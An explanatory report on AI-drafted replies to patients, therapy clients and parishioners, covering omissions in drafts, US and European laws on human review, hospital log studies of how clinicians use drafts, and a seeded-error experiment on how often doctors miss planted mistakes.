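A draft can omit a question that would change the whole reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

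There are also hints that clinicians miss omissions when choosing which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an AI checker over 1,570 drafts at Stanford. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The used drafts had fewer wrong names and incomplete answers, but they more often failed to escalate urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) and left out advice on when to seek further help (by 0.4 points). Each difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 drafts, and the clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending. The checker was also unreliable, exactly matching a doctor's error labels on only half of 100 test messages. The pattern is still plausible because omissions are hard to notice.

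### Compare the wording with how the sender speaks

Claire looks at the last few messages she sent to Ruth. They are short, they don't begin with "Dear", and several tease Ruth about her driving. The draft uses "beloved brother" and "reaching out", which Claire has never written to anyone. It also answers Ruth's joke that Danny would have laughed at the fuss with a solemn paragraph.

This check comes late because wording is the easiest thing to improve, and a draft that already sounds like Claire will feel finished. The Ohio State drafts also did best on rapport. If Claire had begun by replacing "beloved brother" with "Danny", she might have sent a more convincing letter that still did not address Ruth's last sentence.

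### Edit, rewrite or telephone

After these checks, only the sentence about the boots is worth keeping. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says in Dartmouth's account that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than writing from scratch would take. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when the doctor edits less than 30%. These are one doctor's estimates, but by either of them Claire should abandon the draft.

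Ruth's last sentence settles the matter anyway. A letter, however good, leaves Claire waiting for an answer, so she telephones.

*5 action steps for helping someone in emotional pain* (2024), from NIMH, the American government's mental health research institute, lists the steps as ask, be there, help keep the person safe, help them connect with support, and follow up. The question should be direct. GBHEM (2026), the United Methodist agency that oversees clergy education, gives the wording "Are you thinking of suicide?" and reassures clergy that nobody expects them to be experts. UNC School of Medicine's *How to Help Someone Who is Having Thoughts of Suicide* reports that studies have found asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

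Many clergy still avoid the question. The psychologist Karen Mason told Faith & Leadership that they don't know what to say and fear saying the wrong thing. Because a gentle draft that doesn't raise the subject could be a relief to a pastor with this fear, the pastor has good reason to distrust it.

If Ruth says yes, Claire asks whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out. If Ruth has both, Action Alliance says not to leave her alone and to contact a local mental health professional, an emergency department or the national crisis line (now 988). GBHEM is stricter and tells clergy never to leave a person at risk alone. Since Claire is on the telephone, she should stay on the line while she finds someone who can be with Ruth.

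Suppose that Ruth doesn't pick up. Claire then writes this herself and sends it at 9.50:

> Ruth, it's Claire. I just tried to call you and I'll try again at ten. You said you don't see the point of things any more. Are you thinking about suicide? You can tell me, whatever the answer is. If you want to talk to someone before I get hold of you, call or text 988, any time of night. If you think you might act on it, call 911. Leave the boots where they are. I'll find out about the bed in the morning.

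| In the draft | In Claire's message | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks and condolences | News that she has called and will call again | Ruth may read only the first line, and it should tell her that someone is trying to reach her |
| No reply to the last sentence | A direct question about suicide | Claire cannot judge the danger without asking |
| A visit "later this week" | A call at ten | Claire can keep this promise, and later this week may be too late |
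| No other source of help | 988 and 911 | Ruth should not have to depend on one tired pastor overnight |
| "At peace" and a reunion | Nothing | Claire can ask what Ruth believes when they talk |
| A memory of church suppers | The boots | The boots are real, and Ruth brought them up |
| Ruth should call the hospice | Claire will find out | It takes a job off Ruth and does not guess who collects the bed |

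If Ruth still doesn't answer at ten, Claire should ask a neighbour to knock, and call 911 if nobody can reach her. If Ruth answers and is safe, Claire still needs to keep in touch over the following weeks. The Archdiocese of Milwaukee also tells clergy to leave anything they are not trained to do to mental health professionals.

### Messages that should not begin from a draft

Any message with a possible sign of danger, whether suicide, abuse or an urgent symptom, belongs in this group. The sender needs a conversation, and correcting a draft delays it. Researchers have also found replies from models that miss such signs.

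A first letter after a death should not begin from an AI draft either, because its value comes from what the sender remembers about the person who died. A model without those memories will write in general terms or make something up, and Claire's chatbot did both.

The same applies when the sender doesn't yet know enough to advise. A question is often the useful reply to an unexplained symptom or a vague message about trouble at home, but the Dartmouth results suggest that a model may offer an explanation first. It also applies to apologies, though for a moral reason rather than for accuracy. Someone who apologises is claiming to have thought about what they did, and a draft lets them claim this without having done so.

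AI drafts are easier to justify for routine messages. Sarah Preum, who co-led the Dartmouth work, told Connecticut Public that AI could help more reliably with scheduling and repeat prescriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting drafts to a narrower range of messages, or having the model proofread what the clinician wrote.

Sorting messages by subject is not enough, though. In the Ohio State analysis, the vendor's software labelled 62 drafts as answers to clerical messages, such as requests for paperwork or test results. The doctors found that 53% of these drafts had a limitation in delivering information, compared with 40% of the drafts answering general messages. Seven of the 62 handled emotion inadequately and one handled it well. Ruth asks whom to call about a bed, so software could plausibly file her message as clerical. Someone has to read a message to the end before deciding whether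 a model should draft the answer.

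## What does the law count as human review?

The law requires much less of a sender than the check Claire made on the draft to Ruth. Laws in several American states call for a professional to review what an AI system writes for patients or therapy clients, but they rarely explain what the review involves. European law is stricter, but it mostly covers decisions about people and seldom applies to personal messages.

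### California's "read and reviewed" exemption

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the archive copy of the law in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*.

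Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters are exempt whether or not anyone reads them. The law covers a counsellor's messages if she works for a hospital, but apparently not if she practises alone, because it lists physicians' offices and doesn't mention therapists'. It doesn't mention churches either, so a Californian pastor could send a chatbot's draft unread without breaking the law. A hospital would have to label a draft about a patient's illness even if a chaplain had carefully checked it, because only members of certain licensed health professions count as providers, and chaplaincy is not one of them.

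The statute sets no standard for the reading. It requires no minimum time, no comparison with the patient's own message or chart, and no record that the reading took place. The reviewer needs a licence but does not have to know the patient or the specialty. Taken literally, the exemption would cover a letter about chemotherapy that only a dental hygienist had checked, although other rules on what hygienists may do could forbid that. It would also cover forty drafts that a doctor skimmed and approved in a morning. A medical board might answer that "reviewed" must mean something more than "read", because the legislature used both words, but there is little in the text to show what more is required.

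Legislators added the exemption while the bill was under discussion. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists it among the recent amendments. It also describes a rule requiring reviewed messages to carry a notice that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. That rule is not in the enacted law, and the description may be left over from an earlier version of the bill. The notice would have given patients more information than they get now.

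Medical associations supported the exemption because they feared that providers would otherwise lose the time AI could save them, according to *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024). The lawyers advise health organisations to strengthen their review so that it "does not become a rubber stamp of approval", and mention a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

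Hospitals and clinics that break the law may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*. Physicians answer to the state's two medical boards. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reports that in December 2024 these boards expected to set up a way to report complaints but had no date for it. Complaints are a weak way to enforce this rule because a patient who receives an unlabelled message cannot tell whether the doctor wrote it, reviewed an AI draft of it, or sent the draft unread.

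California has since passed a broader law, AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers care informed by a "clinical decision support system", meaning AI whose recommendations or analysis help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The law might cover a draft telling the Groningen patient how long to wait before sending in a sample, but it would not cover one that only offered sympathy.

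The duty in AB 1979 became weaker as the bill advanced. An earlier version required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving clinical decisions based on AI. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version instead requires employers to take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise it. A doctor who is free to overrule the AI but never does could satisfy the July wording. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the signed law by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the duty as retaining judgement in one place and as exercising it in another.

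### May an Illinois therapist send a reviewed draft?

Illinois goes further than California by limiting what therapists may use AI for. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, allows licensed professionals to use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and general messages about the logistics of therapy, and for supplementary support, such as keeping records and organising referrals. The professional remains fully responsible for the output.

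Neither kind of support may involve "therapeutic communication". The act defines this to include written interactions intended to address someone's mental or emotional health, and it specifically lists offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a person in distress. A further clause forbids professionals to let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
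- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

The Illinois act does not mention the case of a licensed counsellor who has a model draft a consoling reply to a client, edits it and sends it herself. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) takes the permissive view that professionals can endorse and deliver AI-generated communications if they judge them appropriate. This view has some support in the act's list, which bars only *direct* interaction between the AI and the client and expressly allows recommendations that a professional has approved. On this reading, the counsellor is communicating with the client, and the model has only helped her write.

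A stricter reading seems closer to the act's wording. The act allows professionals to use AI "only to the extent" that the use counts as administrative or supplementary support. Drafting a consoling reply is hard to fit into either category, because the reply is therapeutic communication. If it fits neither, the counsellor's review would not make the use lawful. The clause on treatment plans still has a purpose under this reading, since a counsellor can use a plan in her own work without sending it to anyone. It is a little strange, though, that she could have AI draft the treatment plan but not the sympathetic note that goes with it.

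The ban on detecting emotions could cause trouble even if Orrick is right. A model that drafts "it sounds as if you are exhausted and frightened" has arguably inferred the client's mental state from her message, and it is hard to write a useful reply to someone in distress without doing so. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that this ban has no exception for output that a professional reviews. The text isn't limited to software that analyses faces or voices, though the legislature may have had that in mind.

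Each violation can cost up to $10,000 after a hearing. Until a court or the state regulator settles the point, a cautious Illinois counsellor would use AI for messages about appointments but write replies to frightened clients herself.

The act exempts religious counselling by clergy, pastoral counsellors and other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, provided that the service is explicitly faith-based and they don't present it as therapy or a clinical service. The exemption would cover Claire's letters to Ruth, but not the work of a licensed therapist whom a church employs to offer therapy, even if she works in the church building and the pastor referred the client to her.

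### Other states draw the line elsewhere

Colorado's 2026 law uses many of the same definitions but treats review differently. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect in August, psychotherapists who use AI for administrative or supplementary support are responsible for reviewing any output they use. AI may generate therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them. AI may interact with clients in therapeutic communication only while the therapist takes part in real time, and the law specifies that reviewing the interaction afterwards does not count.

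This last rule is more precise than anything in AB 3030 because it specifies when the human must be involved. It appears to be aimed at chatbots that talk to a client and leave a transcript for the therapist to read days later. The law doesn't clearly address a draft that the therapist reads before sending. Her best argument would be that the AI never interacted with the client, but she would also have to show that she reviewed and approved any therapeutic advice in the draft.

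The other states' laws range from conditional permission to a near-complete ban. According to National Law Review, Maine and Colorado both let AI produce recommendations and treatment plans if a clinician reviews and approves them. Nevada generally limits psychotherapists to administrative uses of AI, so reviewing the output does not make a clinical use lawful. Rhode Island's law, with limited exceptions, bars therapists from using AI to determine recommendations or plans. Orrick's summary of that law, *Rhode Island*, lists religious counselling among the exceptions. Colorado's act has no such exception, but it regulates people who provide psychotherapy, so it is unlikely to cover an ordinary letter from a pastor.

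California almost joined this group with SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve therapeutic decisions, diagnoses and treatment plans generated by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, partly because it would have required direct approval even for "routine screening determinations". His objection has some merit for screening forms, because reviewers can become complacent when they approve hundreds of trivial outputs, but it is much weaker for personal messages, which a therapist sends one at a time to people she knows. The bill's author has promised to reintroduce it.

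### Europe's stricter tests

In Europe the leading test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. These are decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Article 22 may not apply if a human takes part in the decision, which gives an organisation a reason to add a human for show.

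Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidance on automated decisions, finalised in 2018. They require human oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as oversight. If California used this test, the doctor skimming forty drafts would probably fail it. To consider all the relevant data, the doctor would also have to go back to the patient's message and chart, much as Claire went back to what Ruth wrote.

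In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could itself be the decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Nominal human involvement, such as a bank employee signing the refusal, would therefore not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

Britain rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which brings the test into the statute. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. The Act also made fully automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may fully automate many significant decisions if they offer safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest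 the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including information about health and religious belief.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act stands out because it names automation bias. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, and remain aware of this bias. Requiring awareness is a modest demand, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still approve a bad recommendation, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often that happens. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision rarely proves over-reliance, which suggests that a breach would also be hard to show.

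These tests seldom apply to pastoral emails. A letter of comfort to Ruth doesn't affect her rights or her access to anything, and software that drafts such letters is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The tests are more likely to apply to some clinical messages. Telling a patient that she doesn't qualify for an appointment could be a significant decision if software made it, and the high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients. The GDPR's other rules still apply to what a European minister types into a chatbot, but they protect the recipient's data and don't regulate how carefully the minister reads the draft.

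The AI Act also contains a much looser idea of review. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A diocese could therefore publish an AI-drafted statement about a local flood without a label if its press officer had reviewed it and the diocese held editorial responsibility. A private letter is not published to inform the public, so the labelling duty would not apply to it.

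Article 50(4), like AB 3030, waives the label for text that a human has reviewed but doesn't define how thorough the review must be. The European exemption also requires someone to take responsibility for the publication. Both laws give an organisation a reason to claim it reviewed its text, whether or not the review was any good, because the claim lets it avoid an awkward disclosure.

### Does a duty to review protect the recipient or the system?

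Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies requiring some form of human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. The policies therefore give false reassurance that humans provide a safeguard, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial systems.

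Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case before the system goes into use. Under the same rule, a hospital would have to test whether doctors catch the drafting tool's mistakes before relying on them to do so. AB 3030 does not require such a test, so a hospital could buy a tool that often leaves out urgent advice, have doctors click through its drafts, and drop the disclaimer from every message.

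His argument was about governments, which can deny someone bail or benefits, and it applies only partly here. A patient who gets a muddled message can usually write back, but a person in Ruth's position might not, and a reader who believes her doctor wrote the whole message has little reason to question it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, such as a reviewer, who may have had little control over what went wrong. She compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technological system. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of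 automated flying had left them poorly prepared. Much of the public account centred on pilot error.

A doctor reviewing AI drafts could end up in much the same position. Her hospital chooses the software, writes its instructions and decides how many messages she must answer in a morning. If she misses an omission, the message still has her name on it. Illinois makes the therapist fully responsible for the AI's output. Colorado is somewhat more lenient. The consumer protection part of its law adds no liability for the therapist when a defect is the fault of the AI's developer or deployer, but it doesn't excuse her from reviewing.

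California considered a more direct remedy in AB 2575. The bill would have stopped companies that develop or deploy clinical decision systems from arguing that a professional's failure to override the output was a superseding cause of the harm, which is a later event that can relieve an earlier party of liability. It would also have protected workers from retaliation for relying on such a system or declining to. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight reports that he objected to its standard of evidence and to the labour commissioner's lack of medical expertise. It reports no objection to the liability clause, so legislators may propose that clause again.

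Defenders of these laws can reply that putting one person's name to a message still changes how that person behaves, and there is some experimental support for this. Linda Skitka and colleagues, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), had students work with an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias than the others. In the same group's earlier study of professional pilots, imposing accountability made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

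So Green's criticism does not show that a duty to review is useless. A doctor who expects to explain her message to the patient will probably read the draft more carefully. But this depends on someone being able to ask her about it. Under AB 3030, the review that makes her responsible for the message also removes the requirement to label it as AI-generated, so the patient may never learn that AI drafted it.

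## What do professionals do with AI drafts in daily work?

Hospital software records whether a clinician started from the AI's draft and how many seconds passed before the reply went out, but not how carefully the clinician read. Researchers at several hospitals have studied these logs, and their results are the best evidence on daily use of AI drafts.

### Two pilots in 2023

Stanford ran one of the first trials, for five weeks in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covers 162 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. Each could start from GPT-4's draft or a blank reply, as in Groningen. The average clinician started from the draft in 20% of the replies for which one was available.

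That figure averages the clinicians' individual rates, and those who answered the most messages tended to use a smaller share of their drafts. Across all replies, clinicians used only about one in seven available drafts. The eight primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while the doctors they worked with used about 15%.

The drafts saved no time for clinicians, who still took about four and a half minutes from opening a message to sending the reply. But among the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion also fell. The trial had no comparison group, and more than half of the clinicians did not complete both surveys, so those who liked the tool may be overrepresented. Respondents agreed about as strongly after the pilot as before it that drafts save time, although the logs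 showed no saving. People's impressions of how they use AI are not very reliable, which matters for therapists and clergy because nearly all the evidence about them comes from surveys.

In the same summer, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* compared 52 primary care doctors at UC San Diego who had volunteered to try the drafts with 70 colleagues who had not. The researchers gave half of the volunteers access three weeks before the rest. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time before the doctor began a reply, no clear change in writing time, and 17.9% longer replies.

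Among the doctors who got drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. Nobody can read a hundred-word draft, the length of one the team published, in five seconds. The doctors may have skimmed, but some probably ignored the draft, and others may have clicked on it first and read it afterwards, which the software would have counted as writing.

### New York, Groningen and Columbia

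Later studies covered longer periods, but use did not grow much. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, almost exactly the Stanford rate, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved the model's instructions. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the logs covered more than 55,000 messages. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but the time staff spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving.

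The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only messages that got a reply, as it seems to, staff used about four of every hundred drafts. The rest still appeared on their screens. The researchers could not tell whether staff read the drafts they did not intend to use, but TechTarget, a trade news publisher, quotes their estimate that reading them would increase the time spent on each message by 135%.

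The Groningen clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of their 919 replies. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the drafts with what the clinicians sent, and found that only 43% of the replies that started from a draft had at least a 10% word match with it. That is about a quarter of all the replies. The researchers suggest that some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by mistake.

A quarter may, however, be too low. By the study's other measure of overlap, the replies below the 10% threshold still contained a median of 58% of the draft's words, compared with 16% for replies that started blank. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time, while oncologists did so 21% of the time.

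The Groningen logs give separate times for reading and writing:

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Started from the draft, match below 10% | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft, match of 10% or more | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

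These are medians, so the rows do not add up exactly. Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft wrote faster than those who started from a blank message, but they spent about 19 seconds longer before they began writing. The total times did not differ significantly.

The researchers also excluded the 4% of messages that took more than six minutes to write, reasoning that the clinician had probably been interrupted. This is reasonable for questions about blood tests, but a careful reply to someone like Ruth could easily take longer than six minutes, and they would have excluded it.

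Columbia University's medical centre supplied by far the largest set of messages. Yesil (2026), a doctor who runs a health AI company, reports in a short summary, *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, that researchers analysed 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced the drafting tool in December 2024. Patients got answers 29.5% faster when clinicians used it, but turnaround across all messages was 8.6% slower after the tool arrived.

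Both figures can be true because they make different comparisons. The first compares replies written with the tool to replies written without it, and clinicians may well have used drafts for simple requests that they would have answered quickly anyway. The second covers all messages, including those where the clinician looked at a draft and then wrote something else. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* attributes part of the slowdown to clinicians having to review and perhaps correct each draft. That is plausible, but the study was observational, so other changes at the hospital could also have slowed replies. Turnaround is also a poor measure of time spent reading, because the message may spend most of that time waiting in an inbox.

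Clinicians did not do less work in the evenings overall. For patients' messages that arrived outside clinic hours, using a draft was associated with a 4.52 percentage point increase in after-hours replies. Yesil thinks having a draft made it easier to answer from home. This result is tentative because it changed with how the researchers defined working hours. If it is correct, clinicians have moved some of their reviewing to the end of the day, when tiredness makes them more likely to miss a system's errors.

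### What doctors change and how long it takes

Poursoltan and colleagues examined the changes that physicians made to AI-generated messages. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so common that they took the most time in total. In an invented example, forty scheduling corrections of twenty seconds each take over thirteen minutes, while five clinical corrections of ninety seconds each take seven and a half.

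Doctors may correct scheduling so often because the drafts offer too many appointments. Some of the San Diego doctors complained of this, and the Dartmouth researchers found that drafts included promises of future contact more often than clinicians' replies did. The time doctors spend on a type of edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. A doctor can spot a wrong appointment at a glance and will correct it every time, but may never notice that a necessary question about pregnancy is missing.

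Few drafts go out as the model wrote them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which doctors in primary care, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry used 17.5% of their drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, doctors made few or no changes to about one in seven of the drafts they used. Use later rose to 35.8% in a group that also included nurses. The lowest rate of use among the live studies in the review was 12%, at a health system whose software had generated more than 21,000 drafts.

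Researchers have also tried to estimate editing effort without watching anyone edit. TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden* reports that adapting the models in the Dartmouth study could reduce editing by 26%. The Dartmouth team says someone still needs to measure how long clinicians spend editing. Sarah Preum, its co-leader, worries that doctors will end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". Doctors who work with her colleague Tim Burdick are more positive. According to Dartmouth, they say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. This is their impression, though, and the Stanford clinicians also believed that drafts saved time.

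### Choosing, editing and checking

A clinician who uses a draft may do three separate things: choose to start from it, edit its words, and check it against the patient's message, the chart and what they know about the patient. Logs record whether the clinician started from the draft, and comparing it with the sent message shows the edits, but neither directly shows whether the clinician checked it.

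One reply from the San Diego study illustrates the difference. A patient had written about a prescription, some vaccines and a trip to Thailand. The draft said that the doctor would review the records and let the patient know whether any more tests were needed. The final message said that the doctor had reviewed the records and thought no more tests were needed. This was a small change to one sentence, but the doctor had to open the chart to make it honestly. The text alone can't confirm that this happened, because a doctor who never opened the chart could have typed the same words.

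Even the size of an edit can be hard to interpret. The Groningen paper reports that clinicians "adjusted" 18% of the words in drafts whose text they largely kept. According to a note under the table, this percentage is the difference in length between the draft and the reply, so a clinician who replaced every word but kept the length the same would have adjusted 0%.

Clinicians at Stanford and in New York left about four in five drafts unused. This is good evidence that they didn't simply approve whatever the AI wrote, since they would then have used far more of the drafts. But it doesn't show how carefully they read the drafts they used, or whether they considered the rest. For example, a doctor who always clicks on the blank reply out of habit rejects every draft without judging any of them.

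Averages can also hide differences between individuals. At Stanford, the average rate was 20%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across clinicians. A few clinicians who accepted nearly everything would barely have affected that average. The "reviewed and edited" line in San Diego's messages would not have been a way to identify them either, because the software inserted it by default.

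### Faster replies and careful review pull against each other

An AI draft can save typing, but a conscientious reviewer has to spend time reading it. In Groningen, the extra time before clinicians started a reply cancelled the time they saved writing it, so they could have saved considerable time by using the drafts without reading them.

A hospital that judges its tool by minutes saved could reward the wrong behaviour. If reply times fall by a third, clinicians may be typing less, which is harmless, or they may have stopped checking the chart, and the logs look the same in both cases. Most of these studies found no time savings, which is what one would expect if clinicians were reading the drafts properly, but also if they were distracted by drafts they didn't want. The lack of savings therefore doesn't prove careful review.

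The same pattern may appear in other medical writing. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of generative AI in clinical documentation, users estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes a day. But after the researchers adjusted for other differences, users' documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of non-users. The paper suggests that checking and editing take up part of the time saved.

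The conflict is mildest where a reply takes longer to type than to check. A nurse who confirms that a prescription is ready can compare the draft with one line on her screen. The conflict is much sharper in a letter like the one to Ruth, where checking takes longer than typing. Claire had to reread Ruth's message, recall what she knew about Danny and look at her diary for the week, and she would have had to do most of this even without a draft. To save much time, she would probably have had to skip some of these steps.

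This also complicates Stanford's most encouraging finding, that clinicians felt less burdened. A draft may help with starting a reply, which is often the hardest part, even if the whole job takes just as long. One San Diego doctor liked the empathic tone of the drafts because "it makes me feel better sending it". But people who check less would probably also feel less burdened, and the survey could not show whether clinicians felt that way because the drafts helped or because they were checking less carefully.

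### What is known about therapists and clergy

No comparable logs seem to exist for therapists, counsellors or clergy. Psychiatry is the specialty nearest to counselling in the hospital studies, but the Groningen study included only three replies from psychiatrists. They started all three from the draft, and none of the three reached a 10% match with it. The psychiatrists may have looked at the drafts and then written their own messages, but three replies are far too few to tell. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the San Diego researchers also planned to look at the quality of drafts for messages about mental health concerns. However, those drafts went to primary care doctors, and their quality would not show what a therapist would do with them.

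Surveys of these professions cover AI use in general and seldom cover personal messages. For example, a counsellor who uses AI only to write up her notes would count as a user in the BACP journal's survey, although no client receives those notes.

More figures are available for churches, but they have the same problem. Barna and ChurchTechToday both group emails with other work, so their figures don't distinguish an email to a widow from one about a boiler repair. Figures on AI in sermon preparation also reveal little about how a pastor treats a draft to one person at night, because a pastor normally has days to rework a sermon and delivers it to a whole congregation.

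Even a survey that asked about messages to people in distress would show only who used AI drafts and how often. To learn how pastors treat the drafts, researchers would need the draft, the sent message and some way to tell what the pastor checked before sending it. A hospital has both the draft and the sent message in one system, but a pastor's draft is in a chatbot account and the final message is in an email or on a phone. It is hard to see how anyone could compare them without reading confidential correspondence.

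The hospital rates probably would not carry over to pastors anyway. In most of these hospitals a draft appeared whether or not the clinician wanted one, which is partly why so many went unused. A pastor has to open ChatGPT and ask for a draft, so she has already decided she wants help, and she can keep asking for new versions until one seems right. She would surely use more than a fifth of the drafts she requested. That would not necessarily make her less careful than a doctor, but it removes the main reassurance in the hospital figures, which is that most drafts never reached anyone.

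## How often do reviewers miss errors, and why?

Hospital logs can't show how often clinicians miss mistakes in AI drafts, because nobody has recorded which drafts contained mistakes. Researchers therefore add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to drafts before reviewers see them, then count how many remain in the final messages.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment of this kind and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. The researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor saw 18 patient portal messages with an AI draft for each, and could edit the draft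 before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

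According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI-drafted patient messages. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five doctors caught the error in the draft about a sick child. One doctor corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one message containing an error.

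Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, but 65% to 75% missed the errors. So for each error, between 20% and 40% of the doctors must have edited the message and left the mistake in. These doctors are the harder problem for a hospital, because their edits remove the suspicion that nobody read the draft.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% thought they were safe to use. Eighteen doctors trusted the drafts and 19 had sent a message containing an error, so at least 17 of those who trusted the drafts had sent an error.

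The experiment was small and simulated. A result of 13 out of 20 doctors is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The doctors knew that no child would come to harm, which may have made them less careful, although people sometimes take more care when they know researchers will examine their work. They also had no history with the patients, and a doctor who had treated the child before might have been quicker to worry.

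The most serious limit is that no group of doctors answered the messages without drafts, so the experiment shows how many errors the reviewers missed, but not how many mistakes the same doctors would have made alone.

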